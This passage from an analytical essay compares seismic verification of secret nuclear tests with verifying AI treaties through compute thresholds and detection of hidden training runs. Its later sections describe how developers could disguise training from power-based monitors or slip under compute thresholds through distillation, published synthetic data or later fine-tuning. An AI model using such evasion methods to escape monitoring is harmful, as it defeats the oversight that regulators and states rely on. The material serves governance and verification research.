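No seismologist had reported an explosion. David Schaff, Won-Young Kim and Paul Richards searched for one on five days named in De Geer's scenarios and published their results in *Seismological Constraints on Proposed Low-Yield Nuclear Testing* (2012). They compared the waveforms of known North Korean explosions with the record of a station in north-east China and found no match. They concluded that no explosion that was above about one tonne and well coupled to the rock had occurred near the test site on those days.

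That proviso allows for *decoupling*, muffling an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. In a tight hole, the blast crushes the surrounding rock and drives strong waves into it. In a cavity, the hot gas expands first and pushes more gently on the walls, so less energy becomes seismic waves. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) summarises a 2012 US National Academies report that gives the largest reduction on record as a factor of 70, for an explosion in salt, and suggests a factor of 20 to 40 for harder rock.

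These factors would not easily have reconciled the two findings. De Geer's lowest estimate for the explosion was 50 tonnes. If decoupling had reduced the signal from an explosion of that size by a factor of 40, it would have looked like 1.25 tonnes, about the smallest explosion the seismologists could detect. A 200-tonne explosion would have looked like at least five tonnes.

Miao Zhang and Lianxing Wen's *Seismological Evidence for a Low-Yield Nuclear Test on 12 May 2010 in North Korea* (2015) used waveform matching on records from north-east China to identify an event of about magnitude 1.4 near the test site. They interpreted it as a nuclear test of about 2.9 tonnes. The date was only a day later than De Geer's, and a decoupling factor of 20 to 40 would raise the yield to between 58 and 116 tonnes, within his range.

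The agreement ended when Kim, Richards, Schaff and Karl Koch re-examined the event in *Evaluation of a Seismic Event, 12 May 2010, in North Korea* (2017). They compared its high-frequency P/S ratios with those of known explosions and earthquakes in the region and found that it resembled the earthquakes. Zhang and Wen had also used P/S ratios to argue for an explosion, so the dispute was over which stations and frequencies give a reliable ratio for such a faint event. The later study used more of these comparisons and is the better guide.

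It removed the seismic support for De Geer's case but didn't explain the xenon he cited. A well-muffled explosion too weak for the seismometers to detect is still possible, as is a release from some other nuclear activity.

### Lop Nur, June 2020

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020. According to Liang, this was the first direct US accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory of the test-ban treaty. DiNanno said China had used decoupling to hide its tests.

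On 17 February, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event about 450 miles away at Lop Nur, China's main nuclear test site (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. He declined to say whether Washington had further intelligence.

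Robert Floyd, the head of the test-ban organisation, had already said that its network detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test that day. In a second statement on 17 February (CTBTO, 2026), he reported two very small seismic events at 9:18 UTC, 12 seconds apart. The network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, and both events were far below that level. He said nobody could confidently assess their cause from these data alone.

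Floyd's two statements are compatible, because a network can detect an event without being able to identify it. But they are easy to misread. Liang quotes the 500-tonne figure as the level for "detecting" a test, but the version on CTBTO's site uses "identifying". The difference matters because the network did detect the two events.

NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that watches for nuclear tests, independently found a small signal at the same time. The signal's P waves were strong compared with its S waves, as an explosion's tend to be. But NORSAR cautioned that earthquakes can produce the same pattern, especially in observations from a single station, and that it could not locate the source precisely. It would neither confirm nor refute the American claim.

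China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume testing. Just before describing the alleged tests, DiNanno had mentioned President Trump's announcement that American testing would resume, which made it easy for China to call the accusation a pretext.

### One tremor and several yields

Estimates of the alleged explosion's size depend almost entirely on whether it was decoupled, meaning set off in a large cavity that muffles the seismic signal. Ben Dando, who heads seismology and verification at NORSAR, told Brumfiel that magnitude 2.75 would correspond to perhaps tens of tonnes of TNT in an ordinary explosion, but to hundreds of tonnes or even a kiloton in a large cavity. In *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), the German research institute SWP gives a State Department estimate of 10 tonnes without decoupling. SWP multiplies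 this by 20 to 40 to get 200 to 400 tonnes, and argues that a yield this high points to a nuclear explosion because permitted experiments are less powerful.

This reasoning is circular. The high yield estimate comes from assuming that China muffled an explosion, and it then serves as evidence that the explosion was nuclear. Without that assumption, the estimate is 10 tonnes, which a chemical charge can easily produce.

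SWP also suggests that the second signal came from the cavity collapsing after the blast. Closely spaced jolts can arise that way, but they can also be ordinary earthquakes, as Richard Stone wrote in *Science* (quoted in Law in Action's *Can it Be An Earthquake*). A blast and the collapse of its cavity would have to be in the same place, but the two locations in Floyd's statement are about 60 kilometres apart, so SWP's explanation works only if the location errors are very large. They may be, because the signals were so weak, but errors that large would also make it harder to be sure that either event was at the test site.

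SWP considers the evidence inconclusive but takes the accusation seriously, partly because China has offered no convincing alternative explanation. That is a weak reason, because China may have no explanation to offer if the event was a small natural earthquake that its analysts never studied.

Other searches have not settled the matter. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported finding nothing conclusive in satellite images. It also searched several geological databases and found no seismic event at the site that day, but Floyd's second statement shows that this absence means little for events this small.

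In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020, using waveform matching*, Kitov (2026) reprocessed three days of data from the test-ban network. He estimates that the reviewed bulletin is incomplete below about magnitude 4 in this region. He chose 76 well-recorded events as templates, and software searching for similar waveforms found 30 events between 21 and 23 June, 12 of them on 22 June. The bulletin had listed only one, at 10:38 UTC with a magnitude of 3.87. Because 20 of the 30 occurred between 6:00 and 15:00 UTC, Kitov infers that most came from open-pit mines and other industry.

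Kitov's results show that small tremors are common in the area, but no analyst has reviewed the 30 events, and he does not single out or judge the one at 9:18. His templates also limit what the method could find. A template detects only events close to the one it was recorded from, and Kitov took his from bulletins that begin in 2003, seven years after China's last acknowledged test, so none of them can be a recording of a known Chinese nuclear explosion. A 2020 report that Liang cites suggests that templates from past tests could help the network detect new explosions of a few tonnes or less at the same site. Even then, a good match would mainly show that an event happened near an earlier one, and an analyst would still have to determine its cause.

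On 27 February 2022, stations recorded a larger event, of magnitude 4.8, close to the test site, and it was easier to classify. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) found that the event's waveforms at stations across central Asia resembled those of earlier earthquakes in the region more than those of past nuclear tests. The same comparison is much harder for the 2020 event, for which NORSAR had one good station.

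### Why the readings diverged

The disputes about 2010 and 2020 arose near the limit of detection, where analysts have few stations and weak signals. The Soviet tests produced strong signals, well above that limit. Analysts could identify the explosions but could not measure their yields, because nobody had calibrated the conversion from signal to yield for the rock in question. The alleged Chinese test combines both difficulties, since the signal is faint and nobody outside China knows what decoupling factor to use, if there was a cavity at all.

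When measurements were inconclusive, analysts relied on their beliefs about the suspected state. The Heritage Foundation reasoned that the Soviet missile programme needed tests above 150 kilotons. SWP reasons that China, with only 45 past tests, needs new data for its warheads. Considering motives is reasonable, and the Office of Technology Assessment observed that each side usually makes the cautious assumption that the other would cheat if it felt safe. But rivals make opposite assumptions about each other, so an interpretation that depends on motive will not be neutral.

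A cautious estimate can also mislead when someone forgets whether it errs high or low. Like the Data Centre's screening rule, the 1977 American panel's decision to halve the bias correction erred on the side of suspicion. Officials then used the panel's deliberately high estimates as evidence of a violation.

Scientists did not always support charges made by their own or allied governments. Sykes and Evernden, both Americans, disputed an American charge against the Soviet Union, and NORSAR, in an allied country, declined to endorse the American charge against China. Such independence is better evidence that the data can support a common reading than agreement among allies on a finding that suits them all. In the 2020 case, though, the independent seismologists agree that the data are insufficient.

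Kommersant's Russian summary of a September 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report describes confidential talks in which American officials proposed placing radiation and seismic sensors to monitor for tests. Such sensors could make future events easier to identify, but they cannot add readings for June 2020. The test-ban treaty's on-site inspections are also unavailable because the treaty is not in force.

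On 30 September 2026, the United States set off chemical explosives underground to improve its detection of low-yield nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the explosion took place in a tunnel and imitated a decoupled nuclear test. The experiment should help American analysts estimate how much a cavity muffles a blast. To apply the result to Lop Nur, they would have to correct for the difference in rock, and China would have to accept the correction.

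## Training compute as a proxy for capability

No instrument measures what an AI model can do, so lawmakers use the number of arithmetic operations that go into training it as a proxy. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP matches the most advanced models, and classifies it as posing systemic risk. Its developer must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California and New York have passed laws on the most advanced models, with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

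A monitoring body could use a *compute threshold* to decide when to raise an alarm. Rival states would then have to agree on how much compute a training run used. They would also have to agree on what that amount implies about the model's capabilities, which is much harder.

### Two ways to count

In guidelines for developers, the European Commission (2025) describes two methods. One starts from the hardware:

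C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran, in seconds, and H is the peak number of operations a chip can perform each second. U is *utilisation*, the share of that peak the chips reach. It is always below 100 per cent, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer reported 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, which has a peak of 989 trillion operations a second. Assuming 50 per cent utilisation, the total is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

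The other method starts from the model's design:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of *parameters*, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and D is the number of *tokens*, the fragments of text in the training data. To process one token, the software performs one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. A model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens therefore took about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, P includes only those.

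The short formula leaves out only a few operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, while a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. Across 23 pairs of estimates, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The study recommends that developers report both results and take the geometric mean. The Commission lets developers choose their method, provided they believe the result is accurate to within 30 per cent. Errors this small matter only for training runs close to a threshold.

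Training compute is harder for an outside monitor to estimate than for the developer, partly because the monitor may not know which number format the developer used. Chips can store numbers in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and halving the length typically lets a chip do twice as many operations a second, with some loss of precision. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example could perform 8.6 × 10^25 operations in 100 days at full speed. Erben and colleagues put utilisation in language-model training at 20 to 60 per cent, so if that full speed is the chips' 16-bit peak, the total would be between 1.7 × 10^25 and 5.2 × 10^25. With 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation, it would be between 3.5 × 10^25 and 1.04 × 10^26. A monitor who knew only the chips and the dates could therefore place the total only within a sixfold range, from 1.7 × 10^25 to 1.04 × 10^26, and could not tell whether the run had crossed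 10^26.

### Conventions behind the count

Even an analyst with all the developer's records needs rules about which operations to include. The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the number format. This is reasonable for the common formats, since Erben and colleagues report that a model trained in 32 bits is only marginally better than one trained in 16 bits with the same FLOP. It may not work as well for experimental models that use 1-bit numbers. They estimate that the 6 in the short formula could fall to 0.16 for such a model, but they based that figure on the energy saved. Under the Commission's rule, the total would fall by much less.

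The Commission counts the compute spent generating *synthetic data*, training examples that another model has generated, if the data are private. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Developers don't have to count the compute spent generating public synthetic data, because they may be unable to distinguish these data from other public text. A developer could therefore lower its official total by publishing its data. Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute spent on even private synthetic data if other developers could reuse the data, though they acknowledge that the AI Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation as part of training.

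In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts tasks, receives scores and learns from the attempts that went well. Making the attempts can take far more compute than learning from them. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017 that learned by playing itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move in its practice games and only 10^11 to train on it. Counting only the training step would miss 99.8 per cent of the compute. Erben and colleagues count both. Both also count under the Commission's general rule, which covers all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities.

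The two sets of rules seem to differ when developers build a new model out of old ones. Suppose a developer starts a larger model from ten existing models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the ten, for a total of 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission counts the compute used to train all the weights that went into the new model, for a total of 10^26 FLOP.

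Both leave out the compute used to train the teacher in *distillation*, in which a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". A student trained with 10^24 FLOP counts as a small model even if its teacher took 10^26. The Commission also leaves out exploratory research and failed experiments, which can be the bulk of a company's computing. In *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, concluded from press reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments.

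A treaty could settle these questions by choosing one set of rules for counting training compute, as seismologists agree on how to calculate an earthquake's magnitude. Rival analysts with access to the same training logs should then get nearly the same total. Someone would still have to decide how the rules apply to new techniques. In the EU, the Commission's guidelines are not binding and the Court of Justice makes the final decision, but states with opposed interests may not accept a common court.

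### Why compute predicts capability on average

Researchers expect a bigger training run to produce a better model because of *scaling laws*, formulas fitted to the results of many runs. A well-known one from 2022, which *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) takes as its starting point, is

L = E + A/P^α + B/D^β

L is the *loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token of text. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms shrink as the developer adds parameters or data, and adding either takes more compute. Researchers find A, B, α and β by experiment.

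A low loss isn't in itself a capability. To connect compute with performance on tasks, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, standard tests for comparing models. It gives each model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number on the same scale, so that a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it. GPT-4, from March 2023, has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 2.65.

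They then related a model's capability C to its training compute F:

C = k ln F + b

The slope k measures how much capability a developer gains from more compute, and b measures the quality of the training method. With their average k of 0.168, ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 to C, more than a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Compute is therefore a useful indicator of capability, especially when training runs differ by factors of ten or a hundred.

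According to Erben and colleagues, training compute helps to predict average performance over many tasks but does not reliably predict performance on any one of them. A treaty on dangerous AI would deal with particular tasks, such as breaking into computer networks, rather than average performance.

The formula also depends on how developers train their models. Unlike the physics of an explosion, training methods change every year, and b changes with them.

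### What loosens the link

Better algorithms and better data both let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that data quality may account for most of the improvement. That would be a problem for monitors, because a cleaner dataset does not show up in a chip count or an electricity bill.

Developers also improve a model after *pre-training*, the main run in which it learns to predict text. This *post-training* includes reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) cites estimates that improvements made after pre-training can help as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute. Fine-tuning usually used only about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training, so Heim and Koessler advised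 regulators to count pre-training alone. But a year later, Erben and colleagues, including Heim, reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used about 20 per cent of the compute for its R1 model on post-training. They recommended counting all compute that directly updates the model's parameters.

In September 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Until then, each new GPT had been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, and continuing the pattern would have required about 10^27 FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes the drop largely to OpenAI's focus on post-training.

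GPT-5 was a better model than GPT-4.5 despite using less training compute, so an inspector who ranked the two by compute would have put them in the wrong order. Ho and colleagues gave GPT-4.5 a capability score of 2.09 and GPT-5 a score of 2.65. At their average slope of capability against compute, closing that gap with compute alone would have taken about 28 times as much.

This case is limited evidence against using training compute as a proxy for capability. Epoch's figures are an outsider's estimates and cover only the final training runs. Epoch thinks GPT-5 probably took more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included, so a count of total compute might have ranked the models correctly. Epoch also expected OpenAI's next flagship to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, once the company had learned to scale up post-training.

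Compute used after training also affects capability. *Reasoning models* produce a long chain of intermediate text before they answer, and they tend to do better the longer they work. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without this step. On an index of ten benchmarks compiled by the firm Artificial Analysis, it scored about 50 with reasoning and 41 without, although its training compute was the same.

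Toby Ord argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that extra compute at inference could make a model trained below a threshold as powerful as models above it. He thinks this has limits, since a model of GPT-4's level might be unable to make good use of 100,000 times its normal inference compute. But a threshold that included inference would depend partly on how people use a model, so the same model could be below the threshold for one user and above it for another.

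Distillation also weakens the link between training compute and capability, because a student model acquires some of its teacher's ability without needing as much training compute. A monitor who saw only the student's training run would have little reason to expect that ability.

### How fast the requirement falls

If these changes happened at a known rate, a treaty could correct for them by lowering its threshold on a schedule. Researchers have published several estimates of the rate, usually as the factor by which the compute needed for a given performance falls each year.

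The most cited figure, about 3, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*. It covers pre-training from 2012 to 2023 and measures performance by loss, so it leaves out nearly everything that post-training and reasoning have since added. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, sets this figure beside a guess of about 4 by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and a figure of about 3 from a study of the falling prices of open models. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because neither a guess nor a price trend measures the compute in a training run.

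Ho and colleagues estimate about 6. They looked at how b had risen among the most capable models at each date, leaving out distilled ones, and used k to convert the rise into compute. With b rising by 0.297 a year, the factor is

e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The answer is very sensitive to k, which they could estimate only from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Llama 2 gives a factor of 4, while Llama 3.1 gives 20. They were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. Their range, which also allows for statistical error, is 1 to 50. When they instead used the models with the best training methods at each date, whether or not those were the most capable, the estimate rose to about 9.

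Their calibration set is also narrow. It has twelve models from a single American company, whereas seismologists used known explosions from several rival countries. A broader set would be expensive, since Erben and colleagues describe efficiency experiments at the largest scales as prohibitively costly.

The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The analysis covers models from 2023 to 2025 and measures how quickly the least training compute needed to reach a given benchmark score fell after someone first reached it. This *catch-up* progress includes distillation, and followers benefit from already knowing that the goal is possible. The median across scores was a 16-fold fall each year, and a weighted average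 was about 60-fold.

In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic objected that the result depended on two models whose developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When the author reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell to 44, the median stayed at 16, and the critic withdrew the objection. The critic also objected that the results ranged from a factor of 2 at one score level to about 30,000 at another, which suggests that the method is unstable. That objection is harder to answer. Newer models may also do well partly because developers train them with the benchmarks in mind, which would exaggerate the progress.

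The author's overall estimate was 20, with an 80 per cent chance that the true value lies between 2 and 200. The critic, asked for a forecast, predicted a fall for the year to September 2026 that works out at a factor of about 13. The two were closer than their argument suggested, but both gave wide margins.

### The same run above and below the line

Suppose a treaty is meant to cover any model as capable as one that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. If the compute needed to reach that capability falls by a factor of g each year, in two years it will take 10^26/g² FLOP to train an equally capable model.

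| Source of the estimate | Yearly factor | FLOP needed in two years |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| MIRI, median | 16 | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | 2.8 × 10^22 |

If inspectors establish two years from now that a company trained a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, analysts could still disagree about whether that was enough to reach a given capability. An analyst who assumes that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year would conclude that the run was less than half the size needed. One who assumes a factor of 6 would conclude that it was nearly twice the size needed. Both accept the inspectors' count and can cite published research, but the gap between their estimates of the compute needed doubles every year.

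Some of the spread in the table would disappear if the analysts agreed on what they were measuring. A treaty meant to keep a known capability from spreading should use the catch-up rate, because that rate determines how much compute a follower would need to reach the capability. The factors of 3 and 6 instead describe the efficiency of pre-training and the progress of the leading models. On the catch-up estimates, the run of 5 × 10^24 is far above the line. But even if analysts chose the right quantity, its value would still be uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range of 1 to 50 for the single quantity they estimate, which would put the line anywhere from 10^26 down to 4 × 10^22 after two years.

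If the states wrote a factor into the treaty, every analyst would calculate the same threshold, but it could be wrong by two orders of magnitude or more. The states would know this when they chose the factor. Any state that expected to train models near the threshold would have a reason to argue for one that suited it.

### Compute as a first filter

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, made an early case against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). As quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), she wrote that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". She concluded that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

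Heim and Koessler replied that she had misjudged what thresholds are for. They agree that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for danger, and think it should serve only as an initial filter. A model above the threshold gets a closer look, including evaluations, whose results determine which safeguards it needs. Compute suits this role because developers can estimate it before training begins, outsiders can check it, and small developers stay below the threshold. Evaluations are a better guide to risk, but they are harder to carry out and require a finished model. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), Pistillo and Villalobos similarly defend thresholds as a way to pre-select models that may be dangerous.

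This answers the objection that many large models are harmless. The developer of a harmless model above the compute threshold has to complete some paperwork and a round of tests, but nobody has accused the developer of anything. Listing an event in the test ban's screened bulletin isn't an accusation either.

The defence is weaker for dangerous models below the threshold. A compute threshold excludes every smaller model without any evidence that it is safe, whereas the test ban's screening rule excludes an event only when there is evidence against an explosion. As training becomes more efficient, more of the models below the threshold will have capabilities that once required a training run above it. The EU partly remedies this by letting the Commission classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. But this replaces an agreed number with an official's judgment, which rival states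 would be much less likely to accept.

Heim and Koessler expected efficiency to improve gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust. Erben and colleagues are less confident, because they think algorithmic breakthroughs tend to come suddenly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published two years after Hooker's paper, still treats inference, distillation and low-compute fine-tuning as gaps in compute-based rules. Calling the threshold a filter does not close these gaps, since a model that falls below it is never sent to the evaluators.

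It is also unclear whether the compute threshold should be lowered to account for greater efficiency or raised to account for the growing number of large models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) has a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 so regulators can focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

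Raising the compute threshold over time makes sense if the aim is to watch the leaders. If the aim is to catch a particular dangerous capability, the threshold has to fall as that capability takes less compute to achieve. States would probably divide over this according to their position, because a rising threshold places most of the burden on the country with the largest training runs, while a falling one also catches the countries behind it.

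A treaty could avoid having to infer capability from compute by banning any training run above a fixed number of operations, regardless of the model it produced. Compliance would then depend only on the operation count, and rivals would have a fair chance of agreeing on that count if they used the same counting conventions and could see the logs. But as training methods improved, states could build steadily more capable models without exceeding the limit.

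## Telling what a training run is for

A cap on training compute would let rival states check compliance by counting operations, but many of the dangers a treaty might address depend on what people do with a model. To judge that, a monitoring body would need to know whether a large computation is running, what kind of computation it is, and what its owner plans to do with the result. Physical measurements are good evidence that a large computation is running and increasingly good evidence of what kind it is, but they reveal almost nothing about the owner's plans.

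### Detecting a large computation

A site's chip count indicates its computing capacity, while its power draw shows whether those chips are in use. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of AI's demands on power networks, puts a site's idle draw at 20 to 25 per cent of full power. A 100-megawatt site is therefore busy if it draws 90 megawatts and mostly idle if it draws 22.

Rival analysts would have little to argue about here if they trusted the meter and knew the site existed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats the search for hidden data centres as a separate task, for which states would need chip inspections, whistleblowers and their own intelligence services.

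### Telling training from other work

Total power is a poor guide to whether a site is training a model or running inference, because the two can draw similar amounts. *Unlocking AI Data Center Interconnection Capacity Through Coordinated Grid and Data Center* (2026) compares simulated daily power profiles, in which average power was 98.68 per cent of peak for training and 92.28 per cent for inference. If two governments disagreed about whether a site that drew 100 megawatts for 90 days was training a model, hourly readings could not settle the dispute.

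A faster meter would help distinguish training from inference. In training, the chips all compute at once, then pause to exchange results before the next step, so power rises and falls about once a second. Inference has no such regular pattern, because users' requests arrive at random and the software keeps regrouping them.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) designed software to find this beat in readings from a meter on a site's main supply. The beat drifts because every step waits for the slowest chip, so they borrowed a sonar method for following a wandering tone. In simulated five-minute recordings, the software detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs and raised false alarms on 1 per cent of recordings from sites mainly running inference. It needs only two meter readings a second.

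At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per recording, an innocent site would set off about three alarms a day, because a day contains 288 five-minute recordings. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the recordings into a single test that should falsely flag only one innocent site in 1,000. In 2,000 simulated days at innocent sites, it raised three false alarms.

Two other studies took measurements from real chips. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used the chips' own sensors, which report power, temperature and memory use once a second. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs, including scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining and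 video rendering, on nine models of Nvidia chip.

| Study | Source of readings | Main result | Hardest disguise tested | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated meter for a whole site | At least 96% of undisguised training detected | 87% of runs caught within a day | No measurements from a real data centre |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on one chip's power cables | 97% sorted correctly into training, inference and non-AI work | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule | Only one chip |
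| Rahman and Tajdari | Chips' built-in sensors | 98.2% sorted correctly as training or not | 43–87% detected | Works only if the owner can't falsify the readings |

An owner can disguise a training run by changing its timing or mixing it with other work, but this slows training or takes more compute. Rahman and Tajdari point out that working out how to adjust a model takes about twice as much computation as running it on the same text. Training therefore uses about three times as much energy per token as inference, and an owner can spread that energy use out but can't avoid it. Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. In tests by Kimpson and colleagues, the disguise that best evaded detection needed 93 per cent more compute to train a small model equally well. Nobody knows whether a leading model would need as much extra compute.

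The reliability of an alarm also depends on how common training is. In Rahman and Tajdari's data, 62 per cent of the runs were training, and about 97 per cent of the alarms were correct. The classifier wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the runs that were not training. If inspectors used it to screen 1,000 permitted jobs and 10 hidden training runs, they would get about 31 false alarms and 10 correct ones, so about a quarter of the alarms would be correct.

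Rahman and Tajdari note that users can adjust how readily the classifier raises an alarm, and that a regulator would tolerate more false alarms than a cloud company would. A state that suspects a rival would presumably also tolerate more of them than the rival would. The two would have to agree on the setting in advance, as the parties to the test ban did with their screening criteria.

A regular beat can come from inference on large batches of stored requests, or from the circuits that manage a chip's power, so it doesn't prove that a site is training a model. Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from inference, because most of its compute can go into having the model attempt tasks, which is inference. Unless the treaty defined training, analysts could identify every part of such a run correctly and still disagree about whether the whole run counts as training.

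Inspectors could be more certain if they saw the computation itself. Baker and colleagues describe devices that would intercept the data passing between chips. They also propose that secured computers rerun parts of a declared computation to check that it produces the declared model. Until someone makes such a check, a developer's records are unverified. Much of this equipment has yet to be built or tested against someone determined to cheat. If it worked, rival states could agree on what kind of computation took place and on the code and data that went into it.

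### Dual-use ambiguity

Something is *dual-use* if it can serve both permitted purposes and forbidden or harmful ones. There is *dual-use ambiguity* if analysts with full access to it still can't be sure which purpose it will serve. Secrecy is a different problem, because analysts could resolve their doubts if the owner showed them what it is hiding.

Even complete training records leave it ambiguous what a general-purpose model is for. They might show that the model learned from medical papers, chemistry textbooks and computer code, but it has no separate medical part for an inspector to approve. The same model could help one user design a drug trial and another break into a hospital's network.

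Examining the model's internal numbers would not settle the training run's purpose either. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, observe that methods for translating these numbers into understandable concepts do not yet produce evidence that all AI experts would accept. Even a method that perfectly described what the model can do would not show how its owner will use it.

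A model's use can also change after the inspectors leave, because a developer can often fine-tune it with little compute. An accurate description from the last day of training could be out of date a week later. Baker and colleagues limit their verification scheme to work that occupies thousands of chips for several months, so much fine-tuning would fall outside it.

If a developer trains a model only on weapons data, the purpose of the run is fairly clear. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could restrict military models by limiting such data, but they add that small models may often be enough for narrow military tasks. The runs whose purpose is easiest to recognise may therefore be too small for monitors to notice.

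### A model that finds software flaws

Suppose a government laboratory uses 4,000 chips for three months to train a model that finds flaws in software. The laboratory declares the run and says the model will protect the country's hospitals and power grid. A rival government suspects the laboratory is building a cyberweapon.

The chip count and power readings confirm a large computation, and a fast meter confirms that it is training. The laboratory then opens its records, which show that the model was trained on thousands of programs and rewarded when it found a flaw and proved it by making the program fail. Defenders and attackers both need this skill, whether to know what to repair or where to break in.

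The rival's analysts could look for details that better distinguish attack from defence. Rewards for repairing flaws would suggest defence, while rewards for taking control of a program without being noticed, or practice on equipment that only the rival's army uses, would suggest attack. Analysts on both sides might agree that such details matter.

A developer building a model for defense may still train it to attack, because an attack shows which flaws are serious. Someone who falsely claims a defensive purpose can leave attack training out of the declared run and add it later by fine-tuning, so its absence from that run is weak evidence of defensive intent.

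Staff interviews and whistleblowers could expose a lie about the laboratory's present plans. People have sometimes been the only source of such evidence. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme until defectors exposed it. But the staff may honestly intend to protect hospitals and not know that an intelligence service will ask for a copy of the model next year.

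With full access, both governments could agree on how the laboratory trained the model and what it can do. They would still have to predict how the model's owner will behave. Each would rely on what it already believed about the other, as American officials did when they judged Soviet nuclear tests.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes a rule that would avoid this judgment, though he doesn't endorse it. Developers would have to stop training a large model once it reached a set level on an objective test of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. The laboratory would have to stop even if its explanation was true. Instead of judging the explanation, the governments would have to agree on the test and the level.

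### How arms control handles dual use

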